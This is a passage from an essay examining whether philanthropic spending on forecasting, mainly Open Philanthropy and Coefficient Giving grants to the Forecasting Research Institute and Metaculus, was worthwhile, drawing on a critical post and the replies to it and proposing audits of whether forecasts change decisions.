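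Berger did use forecasting research in the same letter. Citing the Forecasting Research Institute's scoring of its 2022 tournament, he noted that AI models had reached benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or experts predicted. He increasingly saw continued fast progress as the default. He learned from the tournament that the forecasters had been wrong, but this may not have changed his mind, since he also cited measurements by Epoch AI and METR.

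### How much the tools cost

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* appeared in spring 2026. Its author, Marcus, had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, and pointed out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He claimed that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with no tangible results.

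The funder's own records support about half of that figure. In May 2024 Open Philanthropy listed 22 forecasting grants on its website, worth over $26 million, and by July 2025 it listed 31, worth over $44 million. A commenter on Marcus's post put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. Most of that was a $10.08 million award in February, which the July total probably includes, so the year-end total was probably between $44 million and $51 million.

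Four awards account for more than half of the July total:

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | $6.3 million | Research on forecasting methods, and a new platform |
| Metaculus | 2022 | $5.5 million | Forecasting platform and services |
| Metaculus | 2024 | $2.75 million | Forecasting platform |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2025 | $10.08 million | General support over three years |

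The last two amounts come from Open Philanthropy (2024) and Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*. The 2022 amounts come from Longterm Wiki's copies of the funder's records, in *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* and *Metaculus — Platform Development*.

Other sources would have to add about as much again to reach $100 million. One such source was Open Philanthropy's AI programme, which paid $532,400 for Metaculus tournaments that compare language models with people. Marcus also counts investments in Manifold, but he published no list of the funding he included. Another commenter guessed that forecasting gets about $10 million a year of the money for AI and other long-term concerns, and even that figure includes METR and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress.

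Some of the post's smaller figures were also doubtful. The Swift Centre, which helps organisations use forecasts in their decisions, replied that it had never received the millions Marcus attributed to it, and that it earned most of its money from clients. Marcus said he had used totals from the funder's spreadsheets and promised to correct the post. He also wrote that the software developer Sage had received millions. But Open Philanthropy records a forecasting grant to Sage of $550,000, though Sage may have received others.

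These errors do not weaken his argument much, because if forecasting achieved almost nothing, $50 million is nearly as hard to defend as $100 million.

### Whether the money bought the wrong kind of forecasting

Marcus compares enthusiasm for forecasting to that for blockchain because he thinks that in both cases people start with a tool and then look for problems it might solve. If forecasts were very useful, he would expect donors to spend most of their money on forecasting teams or on subsidising prediction markets about important questions. Instead they paid for platforms and software. He contrasts forecasting with farm animal campaigns, which have got hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and with a malaria charity that he credits with saving about 200,000 lives.

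The Swift Centre's representative agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things. In his view, Metaculus and similar platforms needed hundreds of thousands of dollars. He thought donors had never funded the useful part, which is helping institutions apply forecasts to their decisions. The Swift Centre had done such work for leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. The Centre would benefit if donors accepted this argument, but its paying clients are decent evidence of demand, because they could have spent the money on something else. If the clients who need the service can afford it, though, that may be a reason for donors not to fund it.

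Nathan Young, who forecasts for the Swift Centre and has worked for a prediction market, asked why Marcus hadn't counted *AI 2027* and Cotra's report on AI timelines as successes. Both clearly affected the debate about AI. But if Marcus's critics define forecasting broadly enough to count these works among its benefits, they should also count their authors' salaries among its costs.

Better forecasts may also fail to improve decisions because nobody acts on them. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* points out that policymakers often ignore predictions, and argues that governments need to build forecasting into policymaking. The Swift Centre could cite this as a reason to fund its kind of work, but Marcus could equally take it as a sign that governments have little interest in forecasts.

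Coefficient Giving's last call for proposals was already close to what these critics wanted. The funder said it would judge projects partly by how much they could affect high-stakes decisions, and would count evidence of demand from decision-makers in an applicant's favour. It wanted forecasts that guide action. As an example of one that doesn't, it said few people would know what to do differently if a candidate's chance of winning an election rose from 45% to 60%. It also invited tools that explain the reasoning behind a forecast, since a record of accuracy is often not enough to convince decision-makers. Marcus's criticism therefore fits the large platform grants better than the programme's final months. The fund closed before the newer approach could be shown to work better or not.

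### Markets, hobbies and commissioned forecasts

Vivalt thought Marcus was probably right about most of the projects he had in mind, but that his title was far too broad. She has a stake in the dispute, since Grantable, citing the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 tax filing, lists her as a director of the institute. She complained that he had mostly attacked profitable prediction markets and people who forecast to prove how good they are. In her view, philanthropic money is more useful when a funder needs an answer for its own grants, when an agency would use forecasts but isn't allowed to spend money on them, or when research benefits people who don't pay for it.

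Few of the commenters wanted to subsidise prediction markets in general. The two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, have each raised billions of dollars from investors, and much of their trading is on sport. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) writes that markets struggle to connect with real decisions, so their operators may be tempted to turn them into casinos. He has an interest too, because he was losing a grant related to his newsletter.

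Markets are also badly suited to the distant questions that AI funders care about, because traders have to lock up their money. A trader who is certain that an event will happen in ten years, and who could earn 5% a year elsewhere, should pay at most 61 cents for a contract that will pay $1. The price may therefore imply a 61% chance of something that every informed trader considers certain. A market can avoid this by paying interest on the money, but it would still do little to encourage traders to explain their reasoning.

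Marcus would rather ask three smart people what they think. Vivalt replied that this is forecasting too, and that people know how well small groups forecast only because researchers have studied the question.

Vivalt's own example of a useful forecast comes from economists planning experiments. The number of participants they need depends on the size of the effect they expect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, they need about 785 participants, and for an effect of 0.1, about 3,140. A forecast that corrects the expected effect from 0.2 to 0.1 can save them from paying for a trial that would probably miss the effect. Vivalt said that economists had only just begun to use forecasts this way. She accepted that it would be evidence for Marcus's view if they were using them no more often a year later.

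### Paying for the process

A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity and has made many forecasting grants, thought the probabilities might be the least valuable part of forecasting. The grantmaker, a superforecaster giving a personal opinion, had investigated a recent grant that started a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed for that investigation regarded good forecasts as a by-product. They cared more about having to choose a useful question, find out exactly where colleagues disagree, and write down a judgement they could update as events unfolded.

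On this view, further spending to improve calibration is probably a waste, because no important institution would respond differently to a forecast of 65% than to one of 63%. The arithmetic in the first section mostly supports this. The funder in that example switches programmes at 40%, so a two-point error causes a loss only if the true probability is within two points of that threshold, and even then the loss is under 4% of the expected payoff. Small probabilities are an exception, because a funder who relies on a forecast of 1% when the chance of a catastrophe is 3% underestimates the expected harm by a factor of three.

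If forecasting helps mainly through the process of making the forecast, a Brier score is the wrong way to evaluate these grants. A better test would compare teams that make forecasts with teams that spend the same time discussing the decision as usual. AI forecasters would also be a poor substitute, because a think tank that buys a probability for $3 skips the discussion that was supposed to help it.

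The grantmaker agreed with Marcus that effective altruists had been more enthusiastic about forecasting than the evidence justified, but thought it was too early to know whether the money had been well spent. This excuse is better for the Forecasting Research Institute, which had existed for little more than three years, than for Metaculus, which Open Philanthropy had supported since July 2019. Young doubted that Metaculus had clearly changed much in the past five years.

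Berger's letter shows why a funder might be patient. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project to train AI safety researchers. The project became MATS, which now trains several groups a year, each of around 100 people. But Berger chose that example because it succeeded, and a funder also needs to know how many projects that started as slowly never improved.

### Influence that outsiders can't check

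Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that much of his field's influence is confidential. He had more at stake than most commenters because Open Philanthropy had given the institute about $17.5 million in its three largest known awards, including the money for the expert panel. He wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards to adopt as their models become more capable, and had advised senior American national security officials. It had also done research that Coefficient Giving commissioned for its own grantmaking.

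Rosenberg could give few details. The public evidence he offered includes citations in the International AI Safety Report and major newspapers, presentations to government agencies such as the Congressional Budget Office, and the benchmark request for proposals. This evidence shows that people used the forecasting work, but not that it changed their decisions.

Confidentiality is a good reason for silence, because companies don't want to publish how they plan to stop their models from helping to build weapons. But claims of confidential successes are weak evidence to outsiders, since an organisation with no real influence might make similar claims in good faith. Clients are polite, and an adviser rarely learns what they would have done without the advice. Suppose 90% of influential forecasting organisations would report confidential successes, and so would 60% of those without influence.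 A donor who started at even odds should raise the probability of real influence only to 60% after hearing such a report.

A forecast could also change an important decision for the worse, for example by persuading a company that risk is low and leading it to drop a safeguard it later needs. One reader suspected that the Swift Centre's work for AI companies did harm on balance. The Centre's representative couldn't go into specifics but mentioned that its forecasters had worked on many AI safety projects.

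Coefficient Giving is the one client that could easily say more, because it knows what it commissioned from the institute and which grants it was considering at the time. It does not appear to have said publicly what it changed as a result.

### Bed nets or think tanks

Rosenberg thinks it is fairer to compare the institute with think tanks and data publishers, such as Our World in Data, than with charities that can count the hens they help or the lives they save. The benefits of think tanks and data publishers are spread across many readers and are hard to measure. He added that governments and philanthropists are spending billions of dollars on AI policy, so it seems reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out whose predictions to trust.

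That comparison helps a donor who has already decided to fund AI research choose between a forecasting project and a policy paper, but it doesn't help a donor choose between AI research and malaria nets. Rosenberg also admits that most attempts to evaluate think tanks have disappointed him, so a forecasting organisation could compare well with think tanks without having shown that it does much good.

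His arithmetic about the small fraction is correct. The institute's 2025 award comes to $3.36 million a year, and Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical AI safety that year. Even if the award benefited only those grants, it would pay for itself by making them about 2% more effective. But almost any advice looks cheap next to the budget it might improve, and a funder that bought all of it would have little left for grants. The institute needs to show that it improves decisions more than other advice for the same price.

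### What a funder could ask for

Some useful records wouldn't reveal any secrets. The British economics think tank IFS reports that speakers in parliamentary debates mentioned it 224 times in 2025 and that government documents cited it or its research 614 times. A forecasting organisation could publish a similar count every year. The count would measure only use, but donors could see whether use was growing.

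To learn whether forecasts change decisions, a funder could make the following a condition of a large grant:

1. Before seeing a forecast, the client writes down what it would do without one and sends this to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.
2. After the decision, the client tells the auditor what it chose and why.
3. The auditor selects past projects at random, including ones that the forecasters don't consider successes, and interviews the clients.
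4. The auditor publishes only totals, such as how many decisions changed and roughly how much money they involved.

Even a small audit would be informative. If 5 out of 20 randomly chosen projects had changed a decision, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 9% to 49%. That is imprecise, but it would rule out the possibility that clients almost never act on forecasts. The auditor could ask the same clients two years later whether they still thought the change was right. Their answers would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because clients may defend whatever they chose.

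Some clients, probably including national security agencies, would refuse to take part. The auditor should publish the number of refusals so that readers don't mistake the clients who agreed for a random sample.

Rosenberg promised that the institute would publish a more comprehensive account of these questions. It does not appear to have done so yet.

### Forecasting grants without a forecasting fund

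Marcus was pleased that the fund had closed, but didn't expect Coefficient Giving's forecasting grants to fall below $5 million in 2026 or 2027. He had no opinion on whether the grants should come from a separate fund, and cared only whether Coefficient Giving made them.

Another commenter thought the change would probably make the grants more useful, since each fund would presumably judge a forecasting project by the same criteria as its other grants. A project on AI timelines would then have to compete with AI safety research for funding. Coefficient Giving's Abundance & Growth Fund was already doing something similar before the closure. It commissioned professional forecasters at Metaculus to predict the budgets of two American research agencies for 2026 to 2028, and they reported in September 2025. A fund that pays for a forecast from its own budget has good reason to ask only questions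 it needs answered.

The arrangement is worse for research that would help every fund a little. If a better forecasting method cost $500,000 to develop and were worth $200,000 to each of five funds, they would gain $1 million together, but none would pay for it alone. They could split the cost, as funders on Lightcone Commons do, but somebody would first have to notice that all five could use it, which had been part of the forecasting team's job.
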